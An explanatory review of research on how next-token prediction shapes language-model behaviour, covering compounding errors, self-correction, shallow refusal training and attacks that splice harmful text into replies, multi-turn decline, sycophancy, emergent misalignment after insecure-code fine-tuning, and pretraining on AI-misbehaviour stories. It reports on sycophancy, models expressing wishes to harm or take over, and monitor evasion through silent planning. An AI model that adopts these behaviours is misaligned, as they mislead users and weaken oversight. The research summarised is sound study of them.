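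In an early exchange about LeCun's argument, *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, one commenter pointed out that a model can write a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of error can fall as the text grows. Another replied that a long generated text still drifts away from anything a person would have written, and so from anything the model was trained on. The post's author answered that a text can be unlike any human text and still make sense. The second commenter saw the drift in a game of chess with GPT-4. The model made legal moves until well into the game, then lost track of the board and suggested three illegal ones.

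### When one error leads to another

In that game, the model's mistaken idea of the board affected its next moves. Such errors are not independent, and the evidence on them is less reassuring than the evidence on error correction.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn, they named a word and asked for the running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, and nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet when the models answered directly, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would have been 86%.

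To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The model's accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Very large models were nearly perfect when the history was correct but still got worse when it contained errors. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue its context tends to follow errors with more errors.

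The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards success instead of likely continuations, or because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn starts afresh. When given all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% success. If its error rate were constant and its errors were never corrected, that would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

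A model can also make its main mistake in the first word and then produce false claims to support it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) call this snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. When they asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 is a prime number, it answered no and gave the false equation 13 × 745 = 9,677 as support. When asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor. Across three sets of 500 questions, GPT-4 identified 87% of the false claims it had used to support wrong answers, and ChatGPT identified 67% of its own.

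Both models began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. The questions needed several steps of working, so the first word was little better than a guess, and the models then had to write an explanation that fit it. Telling the models to think step by step removed all the errors on one set of questions and cut the error rates on the other two to at most 10% and 30%. Putting the working before the answer mattered more than the total length of the response.

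Newer models also tend to make more errors after an earlier error. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied long factual answers from open models. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, about 50% of claims that followed an unsupported claim were also unsupported, compared with 29% of claims that followed a supported one. Hard topics that produce several errors each could explain some of this difference, but the difference remained when Chakrabarti looked only at answers containing both kinds of claim.

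Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, because their errors increase more in relative terms over the course of an answer. On one benchmark, the results imply these error rates:

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative increase | Unsupported claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 63% | 14% | 72% |
| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | 42% |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | 28% |

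The largest model is the most accurate throughout, so calling it "less reliable" is misleading. But a reader who checks its opening claims and finds them correct would be too confident about the rest.

Automatic monitoring may have a similar weakness. The model's uncertainty about its next token rises at the first unsupported claim and drops by half within a token. Semantic entropy, a detection method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, was about 30% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim.

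### How well models correct themselves

Whether these errors persist depends on how readily a model corrects its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors in a model's own output and in text from outside. On average, models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in outside text. Forcing the model to write a word that signals a correction reduced these failures by 89.3%, so the models already had the ability to correct themselves. The paper links the failures to training text that contains few corrections, which is plausible because writers usually remove their mistakes before they publish.

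*Cross-Context Review* (2026) notes that the 64.5% figure comes from 14 open models that were not reasoning models. Reasoning models correct themselves far more often, but frequent correction can be a sign of trouble. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) examined 6,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B at problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Early, isolated corrections were often compatible with correct reasoning. Wrong answers more often came with serious backtracking that continued and clustered late in the attempt. The two-state model's single recovery rate is therefore too simple, because some attempts seem to reach a point from which they rarely recover.

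Models correct their errors more reliably with outside help. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models divide their reasoning into separate thoughts, find the faulty one and restart from the last good one. The method produced gains of 15% to 31% when a perfect verifier supplied feedback on whether the answer was right. *Cross-Context Review* recommends the simpler measure of having the model review its work in a new session, where the text no longer appears as its own output.

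### When training does not produce a good predictor

LeCun's argument takes for granted that the model predicts each token well as long as the text so far is correct. In the path puzzle of Bachmann and Nagarajan, it does not. Suppose that the prompt lists six one-way links in random order:

7→4, 5→8, 2→9, 5→3, 8→2, 3→7

It then gives 5 as the start and 4 as the goal. Two paths leave 5, and only one reaches 4, so the answer is 5, 3, 7, 4. The easy method is to work backwards from 4 to 7, then to 3, then to 5.

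Teacher forcing makes this method hard to learn. When the model predicts 7 in training, it has already been given the correct 3 and only needs to find the link that begins with 3. It can predict the final 4 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat fails only when predicting the 3, because two links begin with 5.

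Once the model has learned the cheat, it learns nothing about the goal from the later tokens. It has to learn the whole backward search from its errors on one token. A partly correct method gets no credit, because one wrong look-up leads to an arbitrary place. With ten possible operations at each of four steps, only one of the 10,000 combinations works.

Even after fitting 200,000 training puzzles perfectly, the models chose a path at random on new ones, so they were right half of the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. When given a wrong first step, they nearly always followed that path to its end. The mistakes therefore came from guessing the first step, not from errors building up along the path. The same models learned the task when they had to write the path from goal to start.

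Huang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the failure in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026). With two paths, ordinary training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used. Training the model to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100%, although the model still wrote one token at a time. They then built a puzzle that branches at every step, which makes the cheat useless. Ordinary training made progress on this puzzle, but predicting several tokens still worked better in most settings, so the cheat explains only part of the failure. Some diffusion models also solve the original puzzle, according to *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026).

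Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, asked for only the first step of the path, so there were no later tokens that a model could predict by a shortcut. A small model trained from scratch learned to plan three steps ahead but failed at four. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning turned off, reached seven. Xu and colleagues present these results as a correction to Bachmann and Nagarajan, who reported complete failure. The two studies may disagree less than that suggests. According to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), the smallest graphs in the original study had two paths of five nodes, which appear to need four steps of planning, the depth at which Xu and colleagues' small model also failed.

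Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write out the backward search solved twenty-step puzzles after only 20 training updates. Earlier research that they cite taught small models to plan at least 15 steps ahead without writing anything out, by training them on a mix of short and long paths. The failure thus disappears when either the training text or the objective changes. It is a failure of next-token prediction only in the weaker sense, although more text of the same kind would not fix it. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but have not tested, that models trained on novels have a similar difficulty and learn to write endings that follow from earlier chapters without learning to plan those chapters around an ending.

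A limit on silent planning could help with safety. If a model can carry out a long plan only by writing it out, people and monitoring software can read the plan. Xu and colleagues draw this conclusion cautiously, and the limit may be rising. The team that tested GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning had used data up to April 2026 to predict that models would pass seven minutes by 2028, but Astra has probably already passed 15 minutes.

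### When accumulated errors are dangerous

LeCun's formula is most useful for actions that take effect before anyone checks them. Suppose an AI agent takes 2,000 actions in a task, and one action in 10,000 does irreversible damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file. The chance of lasting damage is then about 18% per task. A safeguard that blocks nine out of ten such actions still leaves a chance of about 2%. Better self-correction does not help if the model detects the mistake only after deleting the file.

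The same arithmetic applies to any system that acts in steps, including one trained only for reward. How much harm results depends largely on which actions the deployed agent can take alone and how often something independent checks its work.

Long unsupervised tasks also give errors more time to influence later steps. A person following a calculation may spot a wrong total and correct it before the model builds on it. An agent working overnight relies mostly on its own record. Sinha and colleagues found that past errors also led to new ones in simulated household, research and shopping tasks. Tests between stages, a fresh context for each stage and human approval for irreversible actions all interrupt this process. Monitoring that relies on the model's own uncertainty is a weaker safeguard, because that signal faded quickly in Chakrabarti's experiments.

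The accumulation of errors explains much less about failures in short exchanges than in long ones. A chatbot can give a person in distress a dangerous reply in two sentences. If that reply is 50 tokens long and the error rate is 0.001 per token, it would contain an error only about 5% of the time.

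## How earlier text in a conversation steers the next reply

Sinha and colleagues found in running-sum experiments that wrong totals in the context made further wrong totals more likely. Refusals, tone and users' mistaken beliefs also carry over, and they can affect a two-sentence reply as much as a task that runs overnight.

Pretraining produces this tendency because documents are usually consistent. Suppose half of the training text comes from careful writers, who get 1% of their facts wrong, and half from careless writers, who get 20% wrong. At the start of a document, the best prediction is that the next fact has a 10.5% chance of being wrong. After one wrong fact, the odds are 20 to 1 that the writer is careless, and the predicted chance that the next fact is wrong rises to about 19%. A model that ignored this evidence would have a higher loss.

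A factual error in the earlier text makes further errors more probable in a language model's predictions, because the error is evidence about the writer. This inference is sound when a person wrote the text. During generation, however, the error may be there only because the program happened to sample an unlikely token, and it still raises the probability of further errors.

### Why safety training concentrates on the opening words

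Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that the same tendency, which they call autoregressive consistency, weakens the training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. In its idealised form, for any small $\varepsilon$ there is a point in a reply after which the base model gives the actual next token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$.

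One test used two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 256 harmful requests, each with a written refusal and a written harmful answer. In both kinds of reply, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off. The base models could therefore continue a refusal quite well once it had begun.

Safety training has little to teach about the rest of a refusal, because the base model already predicts it well once the refusal has begun. With the cross-entropy loss, the push on the correct token's score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives 2% to an opening "Sorry" and 99% to a token halfway through the refusal, the pushes are 0.98 and 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for supervised fine-tuning and for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better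 and worse answers without a separate reward model. They show that a late token's effect on the weights shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. The first update therefore hardly changes the late tokens, and because they stay predictable, neither does the next. After a limited number of small updates, the model has learned to start refusals but otherwise continues text much as it did before.

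The proof requires late tokens to be almost certain, but their measured probabilities were around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues consider that high for ordinary language, where the same thing can be said in many ways. But at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ their bound rules nothing out, and a late token would still get half of the maximum push. The theory gives a good reason to expect an imbalance but doesn't predict how large it is.

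Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had already described this imbalance in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which concludes that safety training can take a shortcut by changing only the first few tokens. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports the same pattern in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training can also affect later tokens, by an amount that depends on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training reduced the log-probability of each token between positions 20 and 100 of unsafe replies. The average reduction was 3.3 for the baseline method, which makes a token about 27 times less likely. Ordering the training examples by difficulty, known as a curriculum, raised the reduction to 9.0, which makes a token about 8,000 times less likely.

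Attackers can bypass safeguards by getting harmful text into a reply, which the model then continues. Lyu and colleagues found that this can work even when the reply began with a long refusal. To counter this, they take a refusal and create several versions of it, each interrupted by harmful text. They pick the version in which the current model is most likely to continue the harmful text, then train the model to return to the refusal. The other half of the training objective uses ordinary instructions to keep the model useful.

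On Llama-2-7B-Chat, these shares of replies turned harmful, with the lower figures for shorter stretches of harmful text:

| Additional training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text further in |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from any point | 7–21% | 3–6% |

The middle row shows the earlier remedy of Qi and colleagues. Training on recovery from any point also lowered the success rate of another published attack from 34.5% in the original model to 2.5%. On Gemma-2-9b-it, the new method did much better than the earlier remedy against harmful text further in, but worse against harmful openings, at 14–29% compared with 7–23%.

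Each remedy mainly protects against the situations in its training examples. Both keep the cross-entropy loss and still generate text from left to right, so this weakness is due to next-token prediction only in the weaker sense. The objective makes the model tend to continue what came before, and ordinary safety data contain too few examples of replies that go wrong and then recover.

### Why answers get worse over several turns

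Earlier text can also spoil a conversation when nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will answer three hours instead of the correct five.

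All 15 models tested did worse, by 39% on average, when they received an instruction in pieces over several turns instead of all at once. When the pieces arrived together as a list, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction lost little information. Their best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on those answers when more information came.

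On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 91 when all the pieces came in one message and 59 when they came one at a time. It scored 77 when the pieces came one at a time and the user then repeated them all in a final message. That final message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation presumably explains the remaining 14-point gap from the single-message score.

The decline persists in newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test with five models and found losses ranging from 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22 for Qwen3-14B. According to *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna also loses 5.4 points on average when it can retrieve documents. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75 on the first question to 59 on the next, although some follow-up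 questions may be harder.

To measure how much of the loss comes from a model's own earlier replies, Li and colleagues replaced them all with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7, recovering about a seventh of the loss. Scores rose 22 points on tasks that call software functions but fell 13 points on coding tasks, perhaps because an earlier draft is useful when the user wants changes to it. On tasks with right or wrong answers, the replacement corrected 51% of failures but caused 15% of successes to fail.

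Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the final score. Rerunning a failed conversation can improve it by luck, but in a smaller test with Qwen3-14B, the replacements still gained about 8 points over plain reruns. Selective editing therefore looks more promising than deleting everything. Sinha and colleagues found that keeping only the most recent turns helped in the simpler running-sum task, where old turns were unnecessary. Telling the model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem.

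*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) offers a different explanation, that models misread what the user intends. It argues that larger models will not fix this and proposes a second component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. Such a component may help, but training can also fix much of the problem. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used a model's behaviour with the full instruction to teach the same model to respond when the information arrives in pieces. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance.

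Those models still write one token at a time, so continuing text does not inevitably cause the decline. Assistants may answer too early because their post-training consists mostly of complete requests followed by complete answers. Laban et al. and Li et al. tested only assistants, so their results do not show how much of this tendency was already present after pretraining.

### Where agreement with the user comes from

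Researchers have made that comparison for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The usual explanation is preference training. People often rate agreeable answers highly, so the reward model learns to score them highly, and the assistant learns to agree. A small bias in the ratings could have a large effect. For example, if agreement receives 0.2 more reward and the penalty coefficient for moving away from the starting model, $\beta$, is 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^2$, or about 7, which raises a 50% chance of agreeing to 88%.

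Pretraining could also lead a model to agree with claims made earlier in a conversation. Writers seldom state a claim and then continue as if it were false, so a claim in the context makes text that accepts it more likely.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. They measured the odds each model gave its own answer over a wrong one, and how much those odds fell when the prompt suggested the wrong one. If a suggestion cuts the odds by a factor of seven, a model that started at 20 to 1 keeps its answer, but one that started at 3 to 1 changes it. Counting only changed answers would make the first model look less open to influence, even though the suggestion cut both models' odds by the same factor.

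Every base model already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to that of a stranger who was usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons on four datasets, the same suggestion was stronger in the base and finished models in 196 of 200 cases. Some of the effect comes from mentioning an option rather than from deference, since a sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's statement.

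The pattern changed when the user objected after the model had answered. When told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. This fits a tendency to stay consistent with earlier text, which now included the answer. Post-trained models gave up correct answers more often than their base models at every level of certainty. Even among the fifth of answers they were most certain of, the finished assistants gave up between 6% and 52%, depending on the model. In the Tülu 3 family, the version that had received only supervised fine-tuning gave in most, and preference training reduced the problem, so preference training was not always the cause.

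Huang and Cai (2026) reached a partly different conclusion in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, using 741 checkpoints (versions of models saved during training) from 30 lineages (training paths that lead to a finished model). They supplied a verdict on a moral question as the assistant's first answer, had the user disagree, and compared the result with what happened after a neutral message. In most lineages, models gave in to pressure before post-training began. Later training raised or lowered how much they gave in, with a median change of 11 percentage points from base to finished model.

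Yao and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly by itself, whereas Huang and Cai's models had to defend a verdict that the researchers had written. At one stage of OLMo 3 7B's pretraining, the model dropped that verdict 46% of the time even after a neutral message. Pretraining also no longer uses only ordinary documents. In OLMo 3 7B, the extra effect of the user's disagreement rose from 24 to 59 percentage points soon after its developers added data containing instructions, before post-training. Learning to predict this different kind of text may therefore have taught the model to give in.

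Post-training had a clearer influence on which questions made a model yield. For Tülu 3 8B, knowing which questions made the version from the preference-training stage yield removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting which ones would make the finished model yield. Knowing the same about a model trained differently from the same base removed only 19%. An auditor therefore cannot assume that two assistants with the same base model and similar average scores will yield on the same questions.

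*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured three open models after each stage of training. The opinion test below counts how often a model sides with a user's stated view, where 50% is neutral. The social test averages several measures of how models flatter or protect users when giving advice.

| Test and model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Finished |
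|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion, SmolLM3 3B | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Opinion, OLMo 3 7B | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Opinion, Tülu 3 8B | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |
| Social, SmolLM3 3B | 41% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| Social, OLMo 3 7B | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| Social, Tülu 3 8B | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

Most of the increase came before preference training, but OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test came after it, in a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. On a third test, in which users argued against correct answers, base models gave in more than finished ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict Yao and colleagues, because some of the users' objections included reasons and citations, which add new claims to the context.

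Preference training may still contribute to sycophancy. In all three models' preference data, the preferred answers were more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, according to a measure based on the models' internal activity. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from other companies' assistants, which had already gone through preference training. People's liking for agreement could have entered the new models through these example answers, but Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence. All three models are small, and the contribution of preference training may differ in the largest commercial assistants.

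### Mistaken premises and drifting tone

The social test measures accepting a user's premise separately from comforting the user. Yang and colleagues gave the models 3,777 statements that each rested on an assumption and checked whether the models challenged it. Base models accepted most of the assumptions, and later training changed this little in most models. But emotional validation and reluctance to give direct advice rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning in every model family. Much of the acceptance therefore seems to come from continuing the user's text, while fine-tuning adds the reassuring manner.

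The statements were ordinary assumptions rather than delusions, but the same mechanism could apply to someone who believes that strangers are sending them coded messages. A reply that discusses what the messages mean presupposes that they are real, even if it never says so. Once that reply is in the context, it makes similar replies more likely. A model trained to reassure people may also make the belief feel more credible.

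Tone and stylistic habits can carry over in the same way. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had another model check real conversations for places where GPT-5.2 wrongly carried over something from an earlier reply. It flagged 14% of 729 turns. The most common problem was that GPT-5.2 kept to the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had asked for something different. In a few cases, GPT-5.2 repeated or exaggerated a verbose way of reasoning.

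Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. All 96 flagged cases in the three most common categories disappeared, so a long context alone does not explain them. This is weaker evidence about the cause than it appears, because a model can hardly carry over a reply that has been removed. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary is more practical. It often improved the four models' answers and made the typical reply about 25% shorter because the models repeated less of what they had already written.

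## How predicting text gives a model its character

A language model can predict the next word better by inferring what the writer knows, wants and believes, as well as how careless the writer is. In a story or a conversation, the model has several people to keep track of.

Marks and colleagues quote a short story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. In it, Linda hopes that David, a former colleague, will recommend her for a senior job. She doesn't know that he has wanted the same job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Friends usually write warm references, so a model that didn't represent David's ambition might give "lukewarm" a probability of 2%. If a model that did represent it gave the word 40%, its loss on that word would be ln 20, or about 3 nats, lower. Pretraining therefore favours networks that represent what Linda knows and what David wants.

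Characters like David are personas, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines by the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because the persona and the situation together predict the writing.

If $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is what comes next and $c$ is a possible character, the model's prediction behaves like an average over characters:

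$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

The model's prediction is an average of what each character would write next, weighted by the probability that this character is the one writing. With only two characters, one careful and one careless, the formula reduces to the earlier calculation about wrong facts. The formula describes only the network's output, so the network need not store a list of characters and compute the sum.

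*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) credits this idea to the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), Andreas (2022), and Shanahan and colleagues (2023). Marks and colleagues named the idea's application to AI assistants the persona selection model and gathered the evidence for it, but they don't claim the idea is original to them.

### From many characters to one

According to the persona selection model, post-training selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. Even before post-training, a prompt with sample conversations gives helpful characters more weight in the model's predictions. Post-training makes such a character the default and fills in its temperament, its opinions and which requests it will refuse.

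Marks and colleagues distinguish this character from the network that produces it. We can say that David wants a job even if we can't sensibly say that of the program that wrote him. They think the Assistant's aims and beliefs are worth discussing in the same way, because knowing them helps predict what the product will do.

Learning from human text would explain why models sometimes talk about themselves as if they were human. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". OpenAI's o3 has sometimes described running code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie, which a customer might well believe. Developers have little reason to reward such statements, so they probably come from the training text, where nearly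 everyone who writes "I" has a body.

Models also pick up ideas from writing about AI. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. The result suggests that the model drew on those discussions to fill in the goal, but it doesn't show that Claude had one, since the researchers' own words implied it.

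The account matters for post-training. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. Training it to say that it has no instructions would keep the secret, but according to Marks and colleagues, it would also make the Assistant more like a character who lies. Training it to say that it can't share its instructions avoids this. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* raises a broader concern that an Assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers also takes on their values, including ones nobody intended it to have.

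### How insecure code produced a villain

The best-known evidence for the account is a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues describe. Betley's team trained a model to answer simple coding requests with insecure code. In unrelated conversations, the model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

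Marks and colleagues explain it by asking what sort of character would give that reply to that request. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably not a competent, ethical assistant, and may be malicious. Training on the reply makes the Assistant more like that person. In a related experiment with a less harmful result, a model trained to use archaic names for birds answered as if it were living in the 19th century, and stated that the United States has 38 states.

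Training a model on insecure code can make it malicious rather than just incompetent, even though most people who write such code mean well and don't know better. This can happen because the training examples all concern the same character, so the evidence adds up. Suppose careless assistants start out 100 times as probable as malicious ones, and a malicious one is five times as likely as a careless one to insert a given security hole. After one example, carelessness is still 20 times as probable as malice. After three, the two are about equally probable, and after five, malice is about 31 times as probable.

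The result depends entirely on that factor of five. If the holes looked like ordinary mistakes, the factor would be close to one, and malice would never become a more likely explanation than carelessness. The persona selection model could then just as easily have explained a model that stayed friendly, so emergent misalignment alone is only moderate evidence for it.

A better test is to keep the insecure code in the training examples but have the user's message explicitly ask for it. Marks and colleagues report from two 2025 studies that the model then no longer becomes broadly misaligned. An ethical assistant would also write insecure code for someone who wanted an example of it, so the code is no longer evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues compare this with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. The method is called inoculation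 prompting, and developers can use it when they know some of their training examples contain a fault they can't easily remove.

A simpler mechanism may also contribute. When the prompt asks for insecure code, the model already gives such code a fairly high probability, so the cross-entropy loss changes the weights less. The two explanations are hard to separate because the request makes the code both less surprising and less revealing.

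*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that training does more than select a character already present in the pretraining text. After models were fine-tuned only on third-person stories about human characters, the Assistant took on some of those characters' traits. Many were arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. Pretraining text is unlikely to contain a person with that habit, so the model must have attached a new trait to the Assistant because the Assistant resembled the people in the stories.

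### Evidence from inside the network

If the Assistant is one character among many, the network should represent it with much the same internal patterns it uses for other characters. Researchers look for these patterns with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as sarcasm or a particular city.

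Wang and colleagues used the method on versions of GPT-4o that narrow training had made misaligned. According to Marks and colleagues, one feature controlled the misbehaviour more strongly than any other. Turning it up made the model behave worse, and turning it down suppressed the misbehaviour. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance in behaviour, because the researchers changed the feature and the behaviour changed as a result.

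Lu and colleagues found a direction in the network's activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Pushing a model away from the Assistant along this direction can make it lose track of being an AI assistant. Some conversations, including emotional ones, also moved models away from the Assistant, and the models then behaved less like it. A long, distressing conversation may therefore weaken the character shaped by safety training just when the user most needs it.

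Other abilities the Assistant appears to need are also present before post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) trained simple classifiers to read emotional content from models' internal activity and found that the classifiers worked as well on base models as on instruction-tuned ones. Later training rearranged existing representations of emotional content.

But the Assistant differs from the other characters a model can play. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found a core set of features that the Assistant has and characters in written stories lack. The model can reactivate these features while playing another role. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* likewise finds that the Assistant is distinct in both models' internal representations and their behaviour. Marks and colleagues accept that post-training creates some new features, although in one study these made up less than 1% of the total.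 They also warn that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the available evidence towards their own account.

### What the account may leave out

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and they describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. People in the field picture this network as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. The difference matters for safety because making the Assistant trustworthy would be enough only if nothing else in the system pursued goals.

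Post-training might also teach the network when to switch characters, a possibility that falls between these views. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the user is still misled, but an audit for a dishonest character would find none because Bob really doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics.

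One experiment rules out the simplest version of the operating-system view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. On heads, Claude would work out a probability with dice, and on tails, it would help poison a city's water. Asked only to continue the user's message, Claude wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions about a coin flip even when it was writing as the user. The Assistant's preferences may have affected what the model writes outside the Assistant's role, or the network itself may have acquired preferences. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

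Heavier reinforcement learning could weaken the account further. Networks that started from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go without human games, so their goal-directed play can't have come from characters in a text. Marks and colleagues give two reasons why assistants might differ from these networks. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the base model already has, and adapting an existing character is an easier way to earn reward than building a new kind of agent. The first reason is weaker the more post-training a model gets, and the second may not hold for tasks unlike anything a person does, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data.

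Marks and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the account had not seemed to become less useful during 2025, when reinforcement learning expanded greatly. This was an impression rather than a measurement, and it may already be out of date given how much computing developers now put into post-training.

### Does writing about dangerous AI make AI dangerous?

Descriptions of a character can change how a model behaves, even without examples of the behavior. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although no training example had shown Pangolin doing so. The internet contains a great deal of text stating that AIs deceive people and resist shutdown. If a model learns from this text what an AI is like, the warnings could help cause the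 behavior they describe. Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment in 2025.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test of the idea. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, a filter removed about 9% of the pretraining data, including most discussion of AI and hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus documents about AIs, one with documents about AIs behaving badly and the other with documents about AIs behaving well. The added documents made up about 1% of the total. Language models wrote them as research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction and plot summaries.

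The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' goals or be secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The bad option always offers something useful for many aims, such as more resources or escape from shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles and similar sources, and the other 1,503 from textbooks. The added documents covered situations like those in the article questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. No documents were written for the textbook questions.

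The figures below show how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives results after identical post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
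| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The clearest result is in the bottom row, where adding about 1% more text cut the rate of misaligned choices to a fifth of what it had been. The effect carried over to the textbook questions, so the model had not simply memorised answers. It also persisted after post-training: without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the extra text made misaligned choices 13% of the time, compared with 35% for the model trained on ordinary text.

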